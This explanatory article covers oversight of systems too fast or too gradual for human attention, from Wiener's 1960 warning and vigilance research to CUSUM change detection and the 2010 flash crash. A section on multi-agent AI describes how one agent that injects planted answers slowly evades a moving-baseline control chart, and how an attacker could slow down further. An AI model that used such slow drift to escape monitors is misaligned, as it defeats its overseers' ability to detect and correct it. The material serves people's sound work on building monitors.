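# Overseeing AI behavior that is too fast or too slow for human attention

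## The problem as Norbert Wiener stated it in 1960

Human oversight of an automated system means watching it while it is in use, with the power to stop or correct it. The overseer needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Some systems finish before the overseer can act. Others change so gradually that someone who checks them every week never sees a week that looks wrong. Quality inspectors in factories and regulators of stock exchanges faced both difficulties before modern artificial intelligence (AI) existed. People who supervise AI agents, which are AI models that use tools in repeated steps to pursue a task, now face them too.

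Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, stated the problem early and clearly. During the Second World War he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, where the calculation included the gunner's own delay. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* on 6 May, applied the same way of thinking to machines in general.

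Wiener makes most of his argument through two examples. In one, a driver sees danger and moves to stop the car, but by then it may already have hit a wall. In the other, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. The factory keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

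Wiener argued that people may be too slow to correct a machine, even one no more intelligent than its maker. He was responding to the common claim that people can always step in because nothing comes out of a machine that they did not put into it. He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But on a limited range of tasks, machines work far faster than people, so a machine may finish long before people understand what it is doing. Their criticism, in Wiener's words, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

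Machines that learn make the problem worse. Wiener's example was a checkers program developed at IBM. Its programmer chose the factors it considered, such as pieces won or mobility, but the program adjusted their weights itself by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the programmer.

Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he gets no reliable feedback about his body's position. An operator with a working off switch can be in the same state if the machine handles its data at a pace the operator cannot follow. Finding the remedy also takes time. Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library,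 he might have drowned before he found it.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers program had beaten, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. His main argument, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that it can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past alarms about technology, quotes him as writing, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

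Samuel's argument is about where a machine's goals come from, and it leaves the question of timing open. Even if he was entirely right, a program that does exactly what its instructions require can still do it ten thousand times before anyone sees that the instructions were a mistake. The bottle factory has no will of its own, but it ruins its owner by following its orders. Samuel's reply is stronger against Wiener's more dramatic passages, which compare machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters.

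Samuel did not soften his position in later writing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writings showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, judged the fears largely unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Samuel also credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, which was the premise Wiener had started from.

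The two men agreed more about human failings than their quarrel suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said that machines would start a war only if people created a setup in which they could. He also returned to the factory that produces more than its market can absorb. By then he worried less about machines rebelling than about people handing over decisions and no longer paying attention.

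### Two conditions on timing

The car example leads to a condition that any oversight of a fast system has to meet. Start a clock when the harmful behavior begins. Then:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can prevent or undo the harm

The first term is the detection delay, the time from the start of the behavior until a person or program raises an alert.

A wall comes into view 60 meters ahead of a car. The driver needs 1.5 seconds from first sight to press the brake pedal, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 meters per second every second. A car moving at *v* meters per second needs *v*²/14 meters to stop. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h) the braking distance is 28.6 meters, so braking must begin within the first 31.4 meters, which the car covers in 1.57 seconds. The driver stops 1.4 meters from the wall. At 25 meters per second (90 km/h), a quarter faster,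 the braking distance grows to 44.6 meters and the time available to react falls by three-fifths, to 0.61 seconds. The same driver now hits the wall at about 63 km/h.

An automatic brake that responded in 0.2 seconds would still stop the faster car, with about ten meters left. Above roughly 104 km/h even an instant response fails, because braking alone takes more than 60 meters. At 144 km/h the car reaches the wall just as the driver's foot reaches the pedal, which is Wiener's case. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* starts from the same division of stopping distance into reaction distance and braking distance, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to use them.

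The harm done by software often grows with every second of delay. For example, a program might delete 200 files per second from a disk that has no backup. If an alert appears after 2 seconds, and the person on duty takes 20 seconds to understand it and 3 more to halt the program, 5,000 files are lost. If losing the first 500 would be enough to close the business, the deadline is 2.5 seconds, which leaves the person half a second after the alert to think and act.

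The bottle factory fails the same test over a longer period. If the owner's money covers four months of unsold output and it takes six months to learn that the bottles aren't selling, the owner finds out too late, even though every machine runs at an ordinary pace. "Fast" here means fast compared with the feedback. The factory is an example of late information rather than gradual change, since it may make the same number of bottles every day.

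Wiener came nearer to gradual change at the end of the article, in a passage on time scales. Trouble arises, he wrote, whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever of them is the slower. His example of a slow partner was science itself, a process in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so that the individual scientist sees only a small part of it. An inspector who checks a slowly changing system is in a similar position. What the inspector can see in one review period is a small part of the change, and that part has to stand out:

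change per day × days between reviews > ordinary variation between one review and the next

Suppose that 2 percent of a factory's bottles are faulty and that single readings of this share vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Wear in a mold raises the true share by 0.02 points a day. An inspector who compares each week's reading with the last is looking for a rise of 0.14 points, but chance alone gives the difference between two readings a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, five times as large. After 25 weeks, the share of faulty bottles has risen from 2 to 5.5 percent, and probably no weekly comparison gave cause for alarm.

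Reviewing less often would make each step larger and easier to see, but it would also let faults run longer between reviews, so a remedy for the slow condition can break the fast one. The inspector also chooses the baseline, the record of normal behavior used to judge new behavior. Here the baseline moves with the wear, because each week's reading replaces the one before it. A fixed baseline from the first week would have shown the rise eventually.

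### What limits the human watcher

The driver's 1.5 seconds is reasonable for someone surprised by an obstacle. In a laboratory, a person waiting to press a single button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to perceive a hazard and begin to brake. These figures all describe responses to a familiar signal where the right action is obvious. A person who has to read an alert and work out what a program has been doing needs much longer, and for most such systems the decision is the largest part of the total delay.

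Reaction time is also a useful measure only if the person is paying attention. Evidence that attention lapses goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition* (1993), recounts that these trained and well-motivated observers missed more and more signals as a watch went on, and that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

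Mackworth built a test that kept the tedium of the job and little else, and published the results in 1948. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. For those who had a break, it recovered completely. Performance improved sharply when a telephone message urged participants to try harder, but a warning that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone made no difference.

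Later laboratory studies found the same pattern. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the loss is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three early curves. In one group, detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent, and in the other two it fell from around 70 percent to a little above half. Responses also slow down. In a 1958 experiment described in the review, people detected fewer signals and reacted later as the session went on, but a 30-second pause every five minutes removed most of both effects.

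Researchers still disagree about the cause. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from its background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for stretches of time. The second explanation matters most for oversight because it involves no fault in the watcher. Someone who learns over an hour that real signals are rare has good reason to become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. People detect signals better when they are frequent, so the few failures of a reliable system are harder for its supervisor to catch. A fast system makes this harder still, because people detect signals less accurately and more slowly when harmless events come faster.

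The tasks were deliberately dull, and the results may not fully carry over to richer ones. In several experiments with between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, performance hardly declined over hours, although people still missed signals throughout. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* tells how one participant, Brian Shackel, kept up his score in 1952 through several nights without sleep. He had noticed a skip after counting 25 clicks, so he paced the room and counted instead of watching. Because the skips were predictable and the test allowed 15 seconds for a response, most of his presses landed in time.

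People also miss slow changes, even when they are wide awake. Sudden changes attract the eye because they produce a visible jump. In 2000 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Steven Franconeri and Rodric Reimer removed that jump by showing people photographs in which an object faded in or out, or changed color, over about 12 seconds, with nothing to interrupt the view. Viewers often missed changes that would have been obvious had they happened at once, even though they were looking for a change. Anyone can remember what a photograph looked like 12 seconds ago, but an overseer who has to notice a shift over several months must rely on much older memories, which probably makes the task harder than it was in the experiment.

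An overseer who notices a problem in time must also be able to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whose main duties become watching and stepping in when something fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent some years monitoring may no longer be good at running the process by hand. Operators also have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

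Bainbridge added two points about timing. Operators who ran a process by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation. An automatic controller can also compensate for a slow failure, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can correct no further. She suggested short periods of manual control in each shift, or practice on simulators, but conceded that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

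### Positions and timings of oversight

A person in the loop must approve an automated process's action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the process and may intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. In that taxonomy, the person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, while the person on the loop stands outside it and can prevent, change or override what it produces. Baum and Laux count only the second role as oversight proper, and in their view someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. In ordinary usage, oversight includes both roles.

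Requiring approval deals with the fast condition by making the machine wait, but this slows the work. If the file-deleting program had to pause 5 seconds for human approval before each deletion, it would run at a thousandth of its former rate, and the person approving would soon be tempted to stop reading the requests. People who supervise AI agents face the same temptation.

Someone on the loop can oversee a system at three different times. The driver and the radar observer do it during operation, which succeeds only where the fast condition holds. A program can take over part of the watching, and one counterargument AI Impacts lists to its own case is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks as well as their arrival. The automatic brake in the example did save the car, but it acted without the driver, and someone had to decide beforehand when it should fire.

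Reviewing records afterwards gives the reviewer time to think and suits harm that people can still repair. Faas and colleagues studied this kind of oversight for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymized conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once, because he or she wanted to check their quality before exposing students to the results. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed anything. The comments mostly made no difference to a student who had received a bad explanation in the second week. Reviewing records leads to correction only when someone uses the findings to change the system, and the time this takes adds to the time spent waiting for the records to be read.

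People can set limits in advance on what a system may do. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene, its users had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Setting a limit is less demanding than making sure of the purpose. A rule that a program may delete at most 100 files per run caps the loss from deletions at 100 files per run, however slowly the person on duty reacts. But whoever writes the rule still has to guess in advance what to count, and a cap on deletions doesn't stop a program from overwriting files.

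## 1954 to 1986: statistical tests for slow change

The inspector at the bottle factory missed the worn mold because each weekly comparison used only two readings. Manufacturers had a better method well before Wiener's article. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality inspection for the Bell telephone companies, drew the first control chart in 1924 and explained the approach in a 1931 book. An inspector measures a process while it is running well, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the readings, and draws two limits, usually at

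μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ

A reading outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside the limits by chance.

At the factory, where 2 percent of bottles are normally faulty and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, the limits are 0.5 and 3.5 percent. A sudden rise to 4 percent would probably show in the next reading. But if a damaged mold raises the true share to 2.5 percent and keeps it there, each weekly reading has only a 2.3 percent chance of passing the upper limit, so the chart takes 44 weeks on average to signal.

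The reason, according to *XCHART Statement* in a SAS software manual, is that each point on a Shewhart chart contains information from a single sample. Twenty readings in a row could lie above 2 percent without any crossing the limit, even though this would happen by chance only about once in a million tries. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, later added rules for such patterns, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the mean. These rules catch some small shifts, but each one adds false alarms.

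### Adding up small deviations

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a more systematic answer in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the deviations from the mean. According to EPFL's entry on the method, Page wrote of a "quality number", meaning a parameter such as the mean, and proposed a criterion for deciding when to correct the process. For a rise in the mean, the rule is

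S₀ = 0

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

and the alarm sounds when Sₜ reaches a threshold H. Here xₜ is the latest reading. The allowance K is usually half the shift that the inspector wants to catch, and subtracting it makes the total tend downwards while the process is normal. A second total, with the signs reversed, catches falls.

For the damaged mold, K is 0.25 points, and a common choice for H is five standard deviations, or 2.5 points. The table covers nine weekly readings taken after the damage. Its last column is for a different test, described below.

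| Week | Reading (%) | Reading − 2.25 | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −0.35 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| 8 | 2.2 | −0.05 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3.05 | 2.55 |

The CUSUM passed 2.5 in week 9, although no reading came near the Shewhart limit of 3.5 percent. In week 2 the total would have fallen to −0.20, so the rule reset it to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the test to radio signals, explains that the reset is needed because a total that is negative when the change comes has to climb back to zero before it can build up evidence. Without resets, the factory's total would fall to about −13 over 52 normal weeks.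 After the damage it would rise by 0.25 a week on average, so it would take another year to get back to zero.

S. W. Roberts of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed an alternative in 1959, now known as the exponentially weighted moving average. Each new value combines the latest reading with the previous average:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent, the next 12.8 percent, and so on. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the standard deviation of z settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is a third of σ here. Three-standard-deviation limits therefore lie only half a point from the mean, at 1.5 and 2.5 percent. In the table, the weighted average passes 2.5 percent in week 7.

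The two-week lead is luck. Over many repetitions, both tests take about ten readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and they give slightly fewer false alarms. In a simulated example from JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, the mean shifts at the 36th sample and the CUSUM signals at the 43rd. The Shewhart chart is a little faster for large shifts. It takes two readings on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, while the CUSUM takes about two and a half, so factories often run both charts. Page's test is still widely used, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for setting it up.

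Neither test detects a deviation that keeps growing much sooner than the Shewhart chart does. For the mold whose wear adds 0.02 points a day, the CUSUM would signal after about eight weeks and the Shewhart chart after about nine, when the share of faulty bottles had passed 3 percent. Measuring every reading against the same fixed mean matters most in this case, and both charts do so, unlike the inspector's weekly comparisons.

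### The delay that few false alarms require

If the inspector lowers the threshold, any of these tests will detect a change sooner but will also give more false alarms. Over the three decades after Page's article, statisticians worked out the best possible tradeoff between detection speed and false alarms.

The result uses a more general form of the CUSUM. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of the observations in the normal state and f₁ their distribution after the change. Each observation x supplies an amount of evidence

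ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

which is positive if x is more likely after the change than before it. The running total becomes Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)). For normally distributed readings this is the factory rule on a different scale, with K equal to half the shift.

The average evidence from one observation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

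where the sum runs over all possible values of x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. As the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out, the evidence averages −D(f₀‖f₁) before the change and D(f₁‖f₀) after it. The total therefore tends to fall while things are normal and to rise once they are not.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged a test by its average delay in the worst case, allowing for the least favorable moment of change and the least favorable readings before it. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the shortest achievable delay for large γ is approximately

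delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

with natural logarithms. A total that rises by D per observation needs about h/D observations to reach a threshold h, and a threshold of log γ is high enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Lorden with the first study of how close Page's test comes to the optimum. Lorden's result was asymptotic: it held as false alarms became extremely rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed that restriction by proving that Page's test is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. No cleverer rule can do better on the same data if f₀ and f₁ are the true distributions.

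Consider an automated system that normally makes an error in 2 percent of its runs. Someone checks the runs one by one, wants to know if the rate rises to 3 percent, and will accept one false alarm per million checked runs. An error supplies log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405 units of evidence, and a correct run supplies log(0.97/0.98) = −0.0103. One error therefore counts for about as much as 40 correct runs. The divergence is

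D = 0.03 × 0.405 − 0.97 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.0022

and the logarithm of a million is 13.8, so detection takes about 13.8/0.0022 ≈ 6,200 checked runs. The next table gives this result along with two variations.

| Change in error rate | Checked runs per false alarm | Runs to detect | At 200 a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1,000,000 | 6,200 | 31 days | 15 hours |
| 2% to 3% | 100,000 | 5,200 | 26 days | 12 hours |
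| 2% to 4% | 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 9 days | 4 hours |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the 31-day detection delay by only five days, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. Doubling the size of the rise shortens it by 22 days. A test can therefore keep false alarms rare with little added delay, but it takes much longer to detect small changes.

For a change this small, the formula sets the threshold higher than necessary. At 13.8, false alarms would be much rarer than the allowed one per million runs. An operator could use simulation to find a lower threshold that gives the allowed rate, and would then detect the rise after roughly 3,000 runs, or 15 days at 200 runs a day. No method of analysis can remove the remaining delay, because the data don't yet contain enough evidence.

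Checking more runs per day shortens the delay in detecting a change, but it also makes false alarms more frequent unless the allowance is tightened. One false alarm per million runs means one in almost 14 years at 200 runs a day, but one every 100 days at 10,000 a day. Keeping false alarms almost 14 years apart at 10,000 runs a day would raise the formula's delay from 15 hours to 19.

The harm during the wait depends on how many runs nobody checks. If the system performs 200 runs a day and someone checks them all, it makes about 62 more errors than usual over the 31 days. If it performs 10,000 a day and someone checks only 200, the delay is the same but it makes about 3,100 extra errors. This wait corresponds only to the detection term in the fast condition.

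### Baselines that follow the drift

The calculations so far use a fixed baseline. Many operators prefer a moving one, such as the average of the past 30 days, because demand, users and products change for harmless reasons. But a moving baseline, like the inspector's weekly comparisons, can hide gradual change completely.

Suppose that an error rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day. The alarm sounds when today's rate is a full point above the average of the previous 30 days. Leaving chance variation aside, yesterday's rate was 0.02 points lower than today's, the rate two days ago 0.04 points lower, and the rate 30 days ago 0.60 points lower. The average gap is

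0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 30)/30 = 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31 points

Once the drift has lasted 30 days, the gap stays at 0.31 points, so the alarm never sounds, even though the error rate reaches 9.3 percent after a year. An alarm with the same one-point limit and a fixed baseline of 2 percent sounds on day 50. The alarm with the moving baseline would sound only if the error rate rose by more than 0.06 points a day, three times as fast as in this example.

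Using a longer history as the baseline helps only partly. Machine-learning engineers use the Page–Hinkley test, which is derived from the CUSUM, to detect changes in the data that their models receive. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) cites a review that counts the test among the ten most popular methods. The paper also finds that users of the test set the reference mean differently from quality engineers and hardly discuss ordinary variation. The test usually takes the average of all observations so far as its reference. Half the drift then enters the baseline, so the gap in the example takes about 100 days to reach one point instead of 50.

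In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both kinds of baseline on AI agents. Five agents, each a language model with its own memory, questioned one another on 50 topics. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. At each step, the researchers summarized the group's state as one number, based on how similar the answers were, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When they fixed the limits using steps 100 to 300, ordinary learning soon pushed the number outside them, causing repeated false alarms. Limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms.

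They then made one agent give a planted phrase in place of its real answers. When the share of planted answers rose to 75 percent over 10 steps, the moving chart signaled clearly. When it rose to the same level over 800 steps, the chart's limits drifted with the group and the readings stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level. They also ran 100 repeated simulations, replacing the language model with a simple function to save money. In these, charts with limits at five standard deviations barely distinguished the slow attack from no attack.

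A CUSUM can still miss slow change if its mean comes from a moving window. In the error-rate example, the gap of 0.31 points is smaller than an allowance of half a point, so the CUSUM's total would stay at zero. With an allowance of 0.25 points, the total would grow by 0.06 a day and eventually trigger an alarm, but an attacker who knew the allowance could slow down further. Helm and colleagues prove that enough agents acting slowly can push a group some distance without raising the alarm rate of a moving Shewhart chart. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

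The proof assumes that readings in the normal state are independent, but their own simulation does not produce independent readings. The conjecture is unproven. The simpler point about the moving baseline depends on neither the proof nor the conjecture, because it follows from the arithmetic above. An operator can limit the damage by running a fixed baseline next to the moving one and replacing the fixed one only after finding out why behavior has changed. The fixed baseline brings back the false alarms that the moving one was meant to avoid, and someone has to investigate them.

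### When the assumptions fail

Lorden's formula holds when the normal state is known, the observations are independent and the watcher can measure the quantity that changes. Factories come reasonably close to meeting all three conditions, but software that people talk to usually does not. The error-rate example shows how much each condition matters.

If the normal error rate is 2.5 percent but the operator has set the test for 2 percent, the total rises slowly even when nothing is wrong. False alarms then occur about every 35,000 runs instead of every million. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observed that most research fixes the false-alarm frequency for one given normal state. He instead fixed the detection delay for a given changed state and made false alarms as rare as possible.

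Dependence between runs causes a similar problem. A brief outage that spoils 35 runs in a row is enough to trigger the alarm, even if the long-run error rate is unchanged. Tze Leung Lai, a statistician at Stanford, extended the classical theory to observations that depend on one another. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Lai's 1981 result on tests between two hypotheses allows observations to influence each other as long as the average evidence per observation approaches a fixed value quickly enough.

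There is little reason to expect successive exchanges with a deployed language model to be independent. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change and tool output feeds into later prompts. Xie recommends treating the interaction as a dependent process, calculating a score after each exchange and applying a sequential alarm to the scores. The score might measure how often people correct the model or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An alarm could lead to human review or to suspending one feature. The article does not test such a monitor.

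The choice of score also affects the delay. If whoever checks the runs notices only half of the errors, the observed error rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent instead of from 2 to 3. This halves the divergence and doubles the formula's delay to about 63 days at 200 runs a day. A good score can also make the test useful on a much shorter scale. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies Page's rule to successive steps in a language model's written reasoning to find the point where the model passes from uncertainty to confidence.

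Newer tests need much less advance knowledge. *E-detectors* (2022) introduced a family of tests that guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms without exact knowledge of either distribution and without independent observations. One way to understand them is as a series of bets. At every step a program places one new unit of money on the claim that the process has changed, and keeps its earlier winnings in play. Its total follows

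Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

where rₜ is the return on the latest observation and λₜ is the size of the bet. The designer sets the returns so that they average zero or less while nothing has changed. The total then grows on average by at most one unit per step, the new stake. A total that must reach a million before the alarm sounds will therefore take at least a million steps on average to do so by chance. After a change, good bets multiply the total and it reaches the threshold much sooner.

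The program can use all the data so far to choose each bet, so nobody has to guess in advance what kind of change will come. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text and images. Its program looks for a feature that separates recent observations from older ones and bets that the next observation will have it. To set a fair return, the program compares each new observation with a fixed calibration sample from the normal period. The formal guarantee holds only as that sample grows large, but in the paper's experiments 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

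In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. A version in which a language model proposed yes-or-no questions soon found the right question, and it detected the shift only slightly later than a test that was given the true direction of the change from the start. A fixed monitor built from sample sentences about ambiance was slow to detect it, even though it targeted the right topic.

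The researchers also monitored clinical notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. Here the quickest versions used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The yes-or-no questions were slower but more useful to the hospital's staff. They showed that doctors now had to reorganize drafts or delete unnecessary material less often, which matched the rheumatologists' reports.

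Zhou and colleagues still assume independent observations, and each of their experiments contains a sudden change. Their calibration sample is fixed, so it does not absorb gradual drift the way a moving window does, but it will also trigger alarms when doctors or patients change for harmless reasons. They add that a question proposed by a language model may detect something that only accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the alarm.

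## 6 May 2010: the flash crash

A CUSUM can take days to accumulate evidence, which is too slow for a falling stock market. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices cross a limit. American exchanges adopted them after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent in one day. From October 1988, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

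Halts of that length suited a market of people, because an hour gave brokers time to telephone their clients, firms time to check their credit, and buyers time to decide what a share was worth. By 2010 the exchanges had set the thresholds for a halt as percentages instead of points. A 10 percent fall before 2 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, and one between 2 and 2:30 stopped it for half an hour. After 2:30, a 10 percent fall didn't stop trading at all. On 6 May 2010, the Dow reached its lowest point at about 2:47 p.m. (all times are New York time), when it was down 9.2 percent. The fall was slightly too small to cause a halt, and even a 10 percent fall would have come too late in the day to cause one.

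By then, much of the trading was between machines. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes more than half of trading to firms that compete on speed, and describes a $300 million transatlantic cable meant to save 5 milliseconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a new chip that prepared a trade in 740 billionths of a second.

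### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The federal regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a joint report on 30 September 2010. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the report's executive summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the market. Investors had worried all day about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These orders are the market's liquidity, which sellers need to sell without pushing the price far down.

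At 2:32 a fund company, which officials identified to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of this size, the company used manual orders and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

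The rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant many willing buyers. At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

With few other buyers left, the fast traders bought and resold contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, that trading alone would justify selling another 2,400 contracts in the following minute, about 12 times as many as the fast traders had absorbed.

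The E-mini fell about 3 percent in the four minutes after 2:41, then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1 percent of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

### Five seconds in Chicago, a quarter of an hour in New York

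*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how the pause worked. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's program checked whether a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent, and if so it stopped all trades. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it did every morning, to find a new starting price.

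The five-second pause interrupted the feedback, though it was too short for anyone to investigate. The fast traders couldn't pass contracts to one another, and there was no new volume to prompt the fund's program to sell more. Buyers could place orders without the price moving before the orders arrived. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so sellers couldn't take their orders elsewhere. According to the staff report, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause.

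The fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause, at roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at around 7,000 a minute, while prices rose rapidly. The recovery therefore depended on buyers returning, and the pause may not have been the only reason they did.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the market with growing delays from about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have stayed away until they could trust their data. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary even if it was not enough. With only one crash and one pause, nobody can separate the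 two explanations with confidence.

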